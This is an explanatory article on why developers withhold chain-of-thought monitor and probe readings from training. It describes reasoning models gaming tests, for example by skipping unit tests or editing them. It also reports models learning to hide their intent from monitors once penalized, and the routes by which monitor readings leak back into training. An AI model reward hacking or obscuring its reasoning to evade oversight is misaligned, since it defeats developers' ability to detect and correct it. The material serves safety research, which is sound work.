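# Withholding chain-of-thought monitors and interpretability probes from AI training

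## Chain-of-thought monitors, probes and the rule against training on them

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or act on a computer. Developers can read this text and inspect the numbers that the model computes internally while writing it. Either may reveal misbehaviour that the finished answer does not show, such as switching off a program's tests so that it appears to pass them.

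Many researchers hold that developers should never train a model on what chain-of-thought monitors and interpretability probes find. Under this "withholding rule", a developer should not reward reasoning for looking clean, penalize it for looking bad, or discard training examples for either reason. The worry is that a model that benefits from looking clean may learn to look clean whether or not it behaves well, and its developer would then have no way to tell whether it does.

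### How a score changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a task, and the model produces a complete attempt, called an episode. A grader, which is a program or model, scores the episode, and the score determines the reward. For coding tasks, the grader often runs unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what it should, and gives a score of 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

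To turn that score into new weights, the training algorithm usually compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 over the average and each failing attempt an advantage of −0.25. For every token in an attempt, the algorithm computes which small change to the weights would have made that token more probable. It then moves the weights in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative:

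Δθ ∝ A × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, A for the advantage, and p for the probability the model gave token xₜ, given the preceding tokens. The sum covers every token the model wrote, in both the reasoning and the answer. Training on a passing episode therefore makes its reasoning more likely, even if the grader never read that reasoning.

The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, which draws on a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues, points out that policy gradient methods such as this one never differentiate through the reward function. The algorithm doesn't calculate what change to the model's internals would raise the score. It makes whatever scored well more frequent, so a trick must turn up at least once before training can reinforce it. If the grader scores the trick as correct, training reinforces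 it just as it would a correct solution. Earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, instead of doing the task, is called reward hacking.

### One episode, read three ways

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how the company gave a reasoning model a partly finished code repository and told it to make all the unit tests pass. In one episode, the model added a few lines to a configuration file that the testing tool loads before it runs anything. The lines made the tool skip every test.

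A grader that checks the output only for failed tests would find none and give the full reward. A programmer who read the change would probably catch the trick because the change is short and crude, although it includes an official-sounding message that the tests are being skipped because some component is unimplemented. The same trick would be much easier to miss in a change of ten thousand lines.

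Before making the change, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it could skip all the tests by defining a certain function, wrote the function out, and concluded that this should work. A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is a second model, or a person, that reads such text and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, with a simple prompt. It flagged far more reward hacking when it read the reasoning along with the actions than when it read the actions alone.

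A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether some concept is present in a model's activations, the several thousand numbers that represent each token at each layer. It is often just a weighted sum of those numbers, squeezed into a range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. In the episode above, a working deception probe might give 0.1 while the model looks through the repository and 0.9 while it writes the lines that skip the tests (the figures are invented for illustration). The score would come without a reason, and it would be only as good as the labelled examples. A probe fitted on lies about geography may give no signal when a model disables a test. But because a probe reads activations rather than text, it does not depend on the model writing anything down.

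### Why the reasoning is informative

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, attributes the frankness of a reasoning model's chain of thought to how developers train the model. During reinforcement learning, the grader scores only the final result, so training changes the reasoning only through its contribution to a good result. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Older models that think aloud only when asked reveal less, because their "thoughts" are ordinary output and have faced the same pressure to look helpful and harmless.

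The paper gives two reasons why a chain of thought may be monitorable, meaning that a monitor can use it to tell whether the model's behaviour has a given property.

One reason is that models have to write out some of their longer reasoning. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only when the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next step. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack can hold must therefore use the written text as working memory. If the worst harms require long planning, at least some of that planning has to appear in the text.

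This argument shows that *some* of the information must pass through the text, but leaves open whether people can read it. To argue that they can, Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that current models learn from human writing and, by default, keep using words roughly as people do. A model could in principle use the same tokens as a private code. It could also write down the innocent part of its reasoning and carry out the incriminating part in its activations.

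The other reason is propensity. A model tends to write down its intentions even when it could do without written reasoning. OpenAI's models, for example, often put the words "Let's hack" in their reasoning before subverting a test. This is a habit that the architecture doesn't require. Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring that relies on it is not generally robust, and that they do not know how much of the success so far comes from this habit and how much from models needing to reason in writing.

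Skipping a test suite takes a few lines of code and little planning, so the model in OpenAI's example probably stated its intention out of propensity, meaning habit rather than need. Training can remove such a habit without making the model worse at its task. If the model needs the text to reason, removing the evidence will make it perform worse unless it learns to disguise the reasoning in a form it can still use. Penalties on the reasoning are therefore likely to undermine monitoring of simple misbehaviour first.

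### First statements of the rule

The central argument predates reasoning models. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's edited version of that list, Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces thoughts that are more aligned and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

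An example shows why the second possibility is a problem. Suppose that out of 100 episodes, a model works honestly in 70, cheats in 27 in ways that a monitor flags, and cheats in 3 in ways that the monitor misses. The monitor therefore catches 90% of cheats. The developer then adds a penalty for each flag, and after more training the flags fall to zero. The 27 flagged cheats may have become honest work, leaving 3 hidden cheats, or they may all have become hidden cheats, leaving 30. The monitor flags nothing in either case, so the developer can't use it to tell which has happened. Obfuscation is a change that makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it correspondingly rarer.

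This can happen without the model intending it. If a cheat receives a reward of 1 and a flag subtracts 1, a flagged cheat scores 0 and an unflagged cheat scores 1, the same as an honest solution. On tasks the model can rarely solve honestly, many of the episodes with a positive advantage will be unflagged cheats, and the update described above will make such cheats more common.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) turned the argument into a prohibition. A model produces an output X by some method M, which a developer can study with an interpretability technique T. Under this rule, the developer may train on X but never on M or T, because T is how the developer finds out that the model is misbehaving. The rule covers both probes and chains of thought, with no exception for mild cases.

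OpenAI's work of March 2025 prompted the rule, but the company's own recommendation is narrower. After OpenAI penalized a model for reasoning that triggered the monitor, the model kept cheating but hid its intentions. The company then advised developers against applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to the chains of thought of frontier models. This advice doesn't cover light or indirect pressure, and it doesn't address probes. OpenAI reported that light pressure could even produce more capable and better aligned models, and hoped that later research would find a safe way to apply it. It recommended restraint in the meantime because a developer would find it hard to notice when a model begins to hide its intent.

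The rule has a strict form and a conditional one, and people who agree with Yudkowsky's sentence may still disagree about which to adopt. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has objected to the strict form. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum essay that surveys the debate, quotes his argument at length. Nanda observes that all training optimizes for some stand-in for good behaviour. By convention, developers may do this with outputs but not with chains of thought. He sees no principled reason to draw the line there, and thinks the answer depends on facts nobody has yet established. Some of the things developers most want to know, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought it was being observed, may be far easier to specify from its internals than from its behaviour.

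The essay sides partly with Nanda and favours using some such stand-ins in training. It also accepts the premise of the withholding rule, that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it has not been used in training. A developer with several detectors could train on some and hold the others back, and would then have to decide which to use for each purpose. Korbak and colleagues similarly allow that supervising the reasoning process might improve a model's alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, and they warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving chains of thought could rule out useful methods. The strict rule has one clear advantage over these more permissive positions, which is that a developer can follow it without knowing how much pressure is too much, something nobody knows at present.

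### Diagnostic use, accountability use and a school test

The underlying problem is much older than AI. An organization can use an indicator diagnostically, only to learn how things stand, or for accountability, by rewarding or penalizing the thing measured according to its score. Two observations from the 1970s describe what tends to happen when an indicator moves from the first use to the second. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more likely they are to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

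Goodhart's law describes how a measure can stop tracking what it measures once it becomes a target. Campbell's law adds that the pressure can also damage the thing being measured. Both can happen when developers train a model against a chain-of-thought monitor. The monitor's flags may stop tracking cheating, and the written reasoning, where the model used to do its thinking, may become text produced to satisfy the monitor.

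American schools provide a quantified precedent. In the 1990s, Texas tested its pupils each year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. A sample of Texas pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no stakes for pupils or staff. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains on the two tests in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between different tests. For scale, moving from large to small classes in Tennessee had raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

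Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on the federal test, the NAEP, by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the state test, the TAAS, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour narrowed sharply on the TAAS but widened slightly on the NAEP.

A smaller part of the same study is even closer to a monitor's situation. The researchers gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken the TAAS. School averages on the three outside tests were strongly correlated, at between 0.71 and 0.88 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 none). The correlation between a school's average on TAAS mathematics and its average on an outside mathematics test was 0.02. Among individual pupils it was 0.46. The state test could still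 help to tell a stronger pupil from a weaker one, but at these schools it carried almost no information about which school was doing better, and schools were among those with something to gain.

Klein and colleagues stress that their sample of twenty schools from one region is small and unrepresentative. They don't claim to know why the statewide gains on the two tests diverged. The tests may measure somewhat different skills. The researchers also thought it plausible that schools were spending a great deal of time on narrow preparation, since Texas published each year's questions and the next year's test looked much the same.

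Kentucky provides similar evidence. Education Week (1998) reported that the state promised teachers money for improved scores under the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed the state's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, and the teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 RAND study, examined how much of the improvement was real. Koretz later wrote in Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious score inflation in the literature came from KIRIS. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* documents considerable inflation in several states with quite different tests. According to Education Week (2011), a National Academies panel found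 that the gains from school accountability programmes shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations on outside tests.

Koretz's explanation applies almost unchanged to monitors. A test, like an opinion poll, samples a small part of a large domain, and people infer the rest from that sample. The inference is sound enough when the stakes are low, but it fails when high stakes lead people to concentrate on the sampled part and neglect the rest. Koretz adds that this happens even when the test measures what it should. A monitor or probe likewise catches only some forms of misbehaviour, and making it more accurate does not by itself remove the incentive to shift towards the forms it misses.

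### Can an indicator stay diagnostic?

The federal test remained a useful measure in Texas because nobody's salary depended on it. In public life, it is hard to keep an indicator free of stakes. Teachers know which tests count, legislators can attach stakes to any of them, and no one can rerun the 1990s without the TAAS to see what would have happened.

An AI developer has a much better chance of keeping an indicator for diagnosis alone, which makes the withholding rule a good test of whether this is possible. The developer writes the reward function, so an engineer can check in the code whether a monitor's reading enters the reward, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) or the filter on training data. The model's weights change only through updates that the developer applies. Researchers can also build tasks in which they know beforehand what counts as cheating, train one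 copy of a model with the monitor in the reward and another without it, and count what the monitor misses in each. This is much like having a federal test they can run whenever they need it. If the separation fails under these conditions, it seems unlikely to hold elsewhere.

Developers are also tempted to train on the readings. Zvi notes that doing so makes a model look better at once, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people. Users like to see the reasoning, which gives a company a motive to make it presentable. OpenAI suggests leaving the original text alone and having a separate model write a summary for display. A developer who reads a monitor's flags will also want to do something about them, since a warning is of little use if nobody ever acts on it.

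The rule prohibits direct pressure, in which a reading enters the reward, the loss or the selection of training episodes. It does not cover indirect pressure, meaning any other influence that favours models with clean readings. Zvi's post includes a short fable by davidad in which Frog seals the chain of thought off from the gradient and says that no optimization pressure remains, and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. For example, a developer could train two models without scoring their reasoning, read the reasoning of both after training, and release the one with fewer flags. This would follow the rule but still select for clean readings.

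## Where a monitor's reading can feed back into training

Even if developers keep a monitor's readings out of the gradient, those readings can still influence training through selection. To build a reasoning model, developers train a network to predict text, fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout. They then test the candidates, release one and watch it in use. A monitor or probe can give readings at every stage after the first, and at each of these stages someone may act on a reading in a way that changes the next set of weights.

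### From fine-tuning to live use

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on sample reasoning so that it starts with a usable way of working. If they generate eight attempts at each problem and keep the one whose reasoning reads best, the model learns to imitate text that a reader liked. In the reinforcement learning formula, the advantage A is 1 for each chosen attempt and 0 for the others.

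A monitor's reading that shaped one model can also affect a later model trained on the first model's outputs, even if nobody runs a monitor on the new training examples. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on their predecessors' outputs, which may pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor.

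During reinforcement learning, the developer can put a monitor's reading into the reward, for instance by subtracting 1 whenever the monitor flags an episode. If the monitor is a probe, the developer can also add its score to the loss, which is a stronger method. Because the probe is a simple function of the activations, the training algorithm can calculate how each activation would have to change to lower the score, and then adjust the weights to produce that change.

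Discarding flagged episodes favours undetected cheating almost as strongly as penalizing them does. Suppose two of eight attempts at a task pass, both by cheating, and the monitor flags one of them. If the developer ignores the flag, each cheat has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.75. If the developer subtracts 1 from the flagged cheat's reward, the average falls to 0.125 and the unflagged cheat's advantage rises to 0.875. If the developer discards the flagged cheat instead, one of the seven remaining attempts passes, and the unflagged cheat's advantage is 0.86. The penalty also makes the flagged cheat slightly less likely, because its advantage is −0.125, while discarding it neither reinforces nor discourages it.

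A reading can also lead someone to repair the training environment. A researcher who learns from a chain of thought that the model plans to skip the tests may change the environment so that the trick no longer works, or change the grader to detect it. The reading isn't used in any training update, and the grader still evaluates only the model's actions. Korbak and colleagues nevertheless warn that such repairs might put "evolutionary pressure" on the chain of thought over several training runs. Suppose an environment has two loopholes, one that models usually mention before using it and one that they use without comment. Repairs guided by the reasoning will close the first and leave the second open, so in the next run only cheating that the reasoning does not reveal will still earn reward.

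Developers can also compare a monitor's readings across checkpoints, whole runs or recipes (the settings and data that define a run) and continue with whichever has the cleanest reading. Going back to an earlier checkpoint after a bad reading is one example.

Developers decide whether to release a model after its weights are final, but deciding against release usually sends them back to training. OpenAI required its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. In September 2026, the company withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than Astra in tests for deception and for staying within what the user had authorized. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to the press report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If readings of a model's reasoning contribute to such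 a decision, they influence the weights that later training produces.

Live monitoring need not feed back into training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its stronger models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning. Classifiers inspect the activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which read the available reasoning. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By late October, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier training runs without the classifiers, using a reviewer model that reads the reasoning and tool use directly.

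When a monitor's alert pauses training, what the developer does next determines whether the alert feeds back into training. Discarding the interrupted episodes is filtering, and returning to a checkpoint from before the alert is run selection. Closing a gap in the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the model works, is a repair.

### Two tests of diagnostic use

A developer who claims to use a monitor only for diagnosis could mean either of two things.

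A use of a monitor fails the weak test if any gradient depends on the monitor's reading. This means that changing only the reading, with the tasks, the grader and the model's attempts held fixed, would change some update, either directly or by changing which examples are picked for training. Developers can run this test on a grader directly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests taking random episodes, altering only the chain of thought, and checking whether the score changes.

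A use of a monitor's reading passes the strict test only if the weights would have been the same had the reading been different. The comparison involves hypothetically changing the reading and rerunning everything after it, including people's decisions, with the same random numbers. If W(r) is the weights that result from reading r, then W(r) must equal W(r′) for every other reading r′ the monitor could have given. This applies to the weights of the current model and of any later model that the reading influences.

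The table shows the results of both tests and a rough upper limit, in bits, on the information a reading can pass on. Choosing among *n* equally likely options conveys log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two conveys 1 bit and a choice among eight conveys 3.

| Point in development | Does the reading reach the gradient (weak test)? | Information passed, at most | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reasoning chosen because it reads well | Yes: fails | 3 bits per example when choosing the best of eight | Fails |
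| Reward term | Yes: fails | 1 bit per episode for a flag, about 3.3 for a ten-point score | Fails |
| Loss term on a probe | Yes: fails | A direction of change for the activations at every token | Fails |
| Filtering of training episodes | Yes: fails | 1 bit per episode | Fails |
| Repair of an environment or grader | No: passes | Roughly a sentence per repair | Fails |
| Choice of checkpoint, run or recipe | No: passes | 1 bit for a choice between two, 3 bits among eight | Fails |
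| Decision to release | No: passes | 1 bit per decision | Fails if a refusal leads to more training |
| Live monitoring with no feedback | No: passes | None | Passes |

Filtering episodes with a monitor can pass far more information into training than using the monitor to choose between checkpoints. If a monitor flags 1% of a million episodes, a filter based on its flags can pass on about 81,000 bits, while a developer who chooses among four checkpoints on twenty occasions passes on at most 40. Flags are also more specific. Each one is tied to the particular words of an episode, so over many episodes training can pick out the phrases that draw flags. A choice between runs provides only one judgment of a whole model and can select only among differences that already exist.

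However, the number of bits measures how finely a monitor's readings can steer training, and is a poor guide to how much they can change the resulting model. A single bit may decide between a recipe that produces models that state their intentions and one that produces models that do not. The effect of choosing between runs therefore needs separate evidence.

Nearly every use of a reading that a developer acts on fails the strict test. During development, people want a reading because it might change what they do, and most of what they do affects some model's weights. Actions that don't involve training, such as blocking a dangerous command, alerting a security team or withdrawing a user's access, pass the test. But even these fail if someone later uses the same incident to design the next training run.

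OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned and improved the model's alignment before restoring limited access. If the model's reasoning revealed any of those failures, the episode fails the strict test, although ignoring them would plainly have been worse. The federal test in Texas would also fail the strict test as soon as a legislator changed a school policy after reading its results.

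The strict test is therefore too demanding to use as a prohibition. It is more useful for finding pressure that the weak test misses, and the direction of that pressure matters as much as the amount. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider monitorability when they decide what to train and deploy, and suggest going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training. This fails the strict test, but it doesn't favour models whose reasoning merely looks clean. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes evaluations that, for example, change something in the model's environment and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. A model does badly on these evaluations if it leaves that reason out.

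OpenAI planned to use these evaluations to inform later decisions about models and data, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Selecting for high scores encourages frank reasoning, at least on the kinds of task in the evaluations. But the scores are only indicators, and a developer who selects on them long enough may end up with models that are frank mainly in situations resembling the tests.

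### What developers say they do

OpenAI has stated its policy several times, in varying words. Its March 2025 advice warned only against "strong" pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* refers to an ongoing commitment to "not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) restored the word "strong" and described avoiding such pressure as an aim. A light penalty on suspicious reasoning would break a commitment to apply no direct pressure, but might be compatible with a policy of avoiding strong pressure.

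OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", published on 29 September 2026, instead says that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This rule restricts the grader's input, so an engineer can verify it without judging how much pressure counts as strong. It is close to the weak test for rewards.

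The same guidelines do not prohibit the indirect routes, and in places recommend them. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to the choice of fine-tuning examples. Zvi's outline of them includes reviewing datasets, adjusting graders, analyzing earlier runs and being able to roll a run back. These are sensible precautions, but they all fail the strict test if the people involved have read the chain of thought.

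The Indian Express reports a recommendation that developers track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the model from proceeding. A common way to check is to look for remarks about tests in the model's reasoning. A threshold based on such remarks lets through a model that notices the test but doesn't mention it.

None of these policy statements extends the rule to probes, although OpenAI has used probes to monitor its training runs. The statements refer to chains of thought, graders and reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internals. His proposal concerns training better monitors and leaves open whether a developer may then train a model against them.

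Pachocki also explains why even the existing rule is getting harder to apply. OpenAI designed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to hide its chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. Newer models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. When an agent writes a plan and sends it to another agent, the text is both reasoning and output, so developers who keep graders away from reasoning need a way to decide which to treat it as.

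Anthropic has said less. In December 2025, it amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on the model's training and safety tests, to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought" (Anthropic, 2025). Since reinforcement learning always alters the reasoning along with the answer, Anthropic presumably means that it does not score the reasoning, but "training on" could also cover fine-tuning on selected examples. The statement leaves out probes and the choice between training runs.

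According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had unclear priorities about keeping monitors out of training when it made Claude Opus 4, and later relied little on chain-of-thought monitorability when arguing that its models were safe. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally broken their policies on this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring during training and on a review before internal deployment, two points at which readings could influence later weights without entering a reward.

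By late 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had published nothing on whether they train against the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues' paper lists eleven authors affiliated with Google DeepMind, more than with any other organization, but they wrote as individuals, and the paper does not commit the company.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's own safety training method, deliberative alignment, shows how hard it is to draw the line. OpenAI used it for o3 and o4-mini. The method has two stages and teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before answering.

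In the fine-tuning stage, the developer gives a model a user's request and the relevant policy, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model that also has the policy rates the results, and the developer keeps the good ones. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. This teaches the model both what the policy contains and the habit of thinking about it.

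During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy again scores the model's responses, but it sees only the answers. OpenAI hides the reasoning from the judge so that the model has less incentive to please it with deceptive reasoning.

The reinforcement-learning stage passes the weak test and satisfies the rule in OpenAI's guidelines. The fine-tuning stage is harder to reconcile with the commitment not to put optimization pressure directly on chains of thought, because it trains the model to reproduce selected reasoning word for word. The two are compatible only if the commitment covers only grading during reinforcement learning.

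There are reasons to treat the fine-tuning stage more leniently than a penalty. The developer selects reasoning that applies a policy well, rather than reasoning that contains no suspicious thoughts. The stage also ends before reinforcement learning begins, so the model does not spend that long run learning which thoughts get flagged. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's review worried that fine-tuning on chains of thought might still teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, so that it never learns to reason openly about misbehaviour. The reader guessed that the effect was probably small if the fine-tuning came first.

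The behaviour of o3 somewhat supports that guess. Redwood Research finds that OpenAI's models quite readily state in their reasoning that they intend to misbehave, and cites o3 as an example. Deliberative alignment evidently did not stop o3 from doing this. But without a copy of o3 that skipped this fine-tuning, nobody can tell whether its reasoning would have revealed such intentions even more openly.

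## What happens when the chain of thought is penalized directly

Measuring how pressure on its reasoning affected o3 would require a second copy of the model trained without that pressure. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison at OpenAI with a less advanced model. They included a monitor's verdict in the reward for one copy but not the other. The paper is the basis of OpenAI's March 2025 advice, and most later experiments on the subject respond to it.

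In one of the paper's two experiments, a monitor read the reasoning of OpenAI's best model without affecting the reward, which shows how much a developer could lose by penalizing that reasoning. In the other, the monitor's verdict determined the reward.

### Detection with and without the reasoning

The model in the monitoring experiment was then OpenAI's most advanced, ahead of o1 and o3-mini on hard problems. During training it had to add missing features to code repositories until all the unit tests passed. Baker and colleagues checked its attempts throughout training with two GPT-4o monitors that had the same prompt. One saw only the model's actions (tool calls and final outputs), and the other also saw its chain of thought.

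To measure how much a monitor misses, researchers need another way to find the cheats. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, and to raise an error that made the testing tool skip them. Both tricks worked in nearly every training environment. Once the researchers knew about the tricks, they could find both in the code with a simple text search, and they used the results as the list of known cheats.

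| Monitor | Early exits flagged | Skipped tests flagged | Both tricks together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, actions and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

The three middle columns give recall, the share of known cheats that the monitor flagged. Precision is the share of the monitor's flags that matched a known cheat. The precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating, and a correct flag on a cheat outside the known set counts as a false alarm.

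Giving GPT-4o access to the reasoning cut the share of cheats it missed from 40% to 5%, even though the cheats were crude and left plain traces in the code. GPT-4o was a weaker programmer than the model it monitored, which matters because developers may have to oversee future models more capable than any monitor they trust. GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker still, did badly, although Baker and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it often failed to give a verdict.

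The 95% figure came from the first prompt the researchers tried. In two misses they examined, the monitor had identified the trick but classified it as acceptable, in one case on the grounds that the skipped tests covered only optional features. With a stricter prompt, the monitor might have caught both.

The monitor also flagged cheats that worked on only one problem. For example, the model decompiled a reference solution left in one task by mistake, and in another task it read the expected answers from the test file. The recall figures don't cover these cheats because no text search could count them. Baker and colleagues found chain-of-thought monitors less effective against a simpler trick, in which a model learns special formatting or trigger phrases that a reward model scores too highly. This takes no planning, so the model may never mention it in its chain of thought.

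### The monitor in the reward

In the other experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a non-frontier reasoning model on the same sort of coding task, but changed the environment so that they could count cheats directly. They let the model edit the tests and the testing framework, although they instructed it not to in the prompt. An attempt counted as cheating if the final code passed all the tests as the model had left them, but failed at least one once the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests and framework. This count is a lower bound on cheating because it misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers into the code. On inspection, the researchers found that editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

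GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it saw only the chain of thought.

The baseline copy earned its reward only by passing the tests, and it cheated more as training went on. Halfway through training, the monitor's recall was almost perfect. Recall rose without any improvement to the monitor, because the model increasingly cheated in ways it described beforehand in its chain of thought.

The other copy earned its reward only if it passed the tests *and* the monitor raised no flag. Baker and colleagues report the results in curves and prose, without a table of rates. Throughout training, this copy produced more honest solutions than the baseline and cheated less. It still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In the earlier example of 30 cheats in 100 episodes, the flagged cheats could become either honest work or hidden cheats, and both happened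 in OpenAI's experiment.

A developer with only the monitor would have seen the flags disappear and the number of solved tasks go up. Baker and colleagues knew these results were misleading only because they had built a separate check for edited tests into the environment.

### What "light" pressure means

OpenAI reported benefits from light pressure on the chain of thought and warned against strong pressure. Both findings come from the same training run, with the same reward throughout, so "light" means early in the run, after relatively few updates, rather than a smaller penalty. A developer who wants only the benefits therefore has to know when to stop.

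The clearest evidence of when the harm began comes from a comparison with rejection sampling, a method that uses the monitor only after training. The developer asks the trained model for a solution, discards it if the monitor flags the reasoning, and asks again, here up to 32 times. Applying this filter to both copies of the model makes the comparison fairer because each benefits from the monitor.

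Early in training, the copy with the monitor in its reward produced more honest solutions than the filtered baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the share of cheats among the solutions that the filter accepted from this copy began to grow rapidly, while the baseline's share stayed low.

By the middle of training, the filtered baseline often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts, because every attempt included a written plan to cheat. This is inconvenient for a user, but it also lets the developer see that something is wrong with the model. Filtering the other copy made almost no difference, since it had already learned in training not to set off the filter.

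Baker and colleagues note that with a reliable measure of cheating, a developer could stop training before the harm began and keep a model that was more capable and equally safe. They had such a measure in this environment, but a developer may not have one for more complicated tasks and subtler cheats. They conclude that developers may have to accept a somewhat worse or more expensive model in exchange for readable reasoning, which they call a "monitorability tax". It remains uncertain how much pressure on its reasoning a model can take in practice, although OpenAI's accidental grading of some models' reasoning, which Redwood Research reviewed, has since provided some evidence about small amounts of pressure.

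### Why the statement of intent disappears

When the monitor is part of the reward, the model gets 1 for an honest solution or a cheat that its reasoning doesn't reveal, and 0 for a failure or a cheat that its reasoning does reveal. Words that reveal a cheat therefore appear only in attempts that get 0, so training makes them rarer. The edit to the tests appears in both kinds of cheat, so some updates discourage it, but updates from attempts whose reasoning doesn't reveal the cheat still reinforce it.

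When a model can rarely solve a task honestly, the smallest change that earns the reward is to make the same edit without writing out a plan.

Penalizing the chain of thought can improve behaviour while making detection worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that on a hard task, 4% of a model's attempts are honest solutions, 30% are announced cheats, 1% are unannounced cheats and 65% are failures. The monitor flags every announced cheat and nothing else. In a simple model of training, each kind of attempt's share grows or shrinks at a rate set by its advantage. Kinds that earn the same reward therefore stay in the same ratio, while those that earn 1 gain on those that earn 0.

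| Stage of training | Honest solutions | Announced cheats | Unannounced cheats | Share of cheats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Rewarded kinds have gained tenfold on the others | 28% | 21% | 7% | 75% |
| They have gained a hundredfold | 67% | 5% | 17% | 23% |
| End | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| End, with the monitor left out of the reward | 11% | 86% | 3% | 97% |

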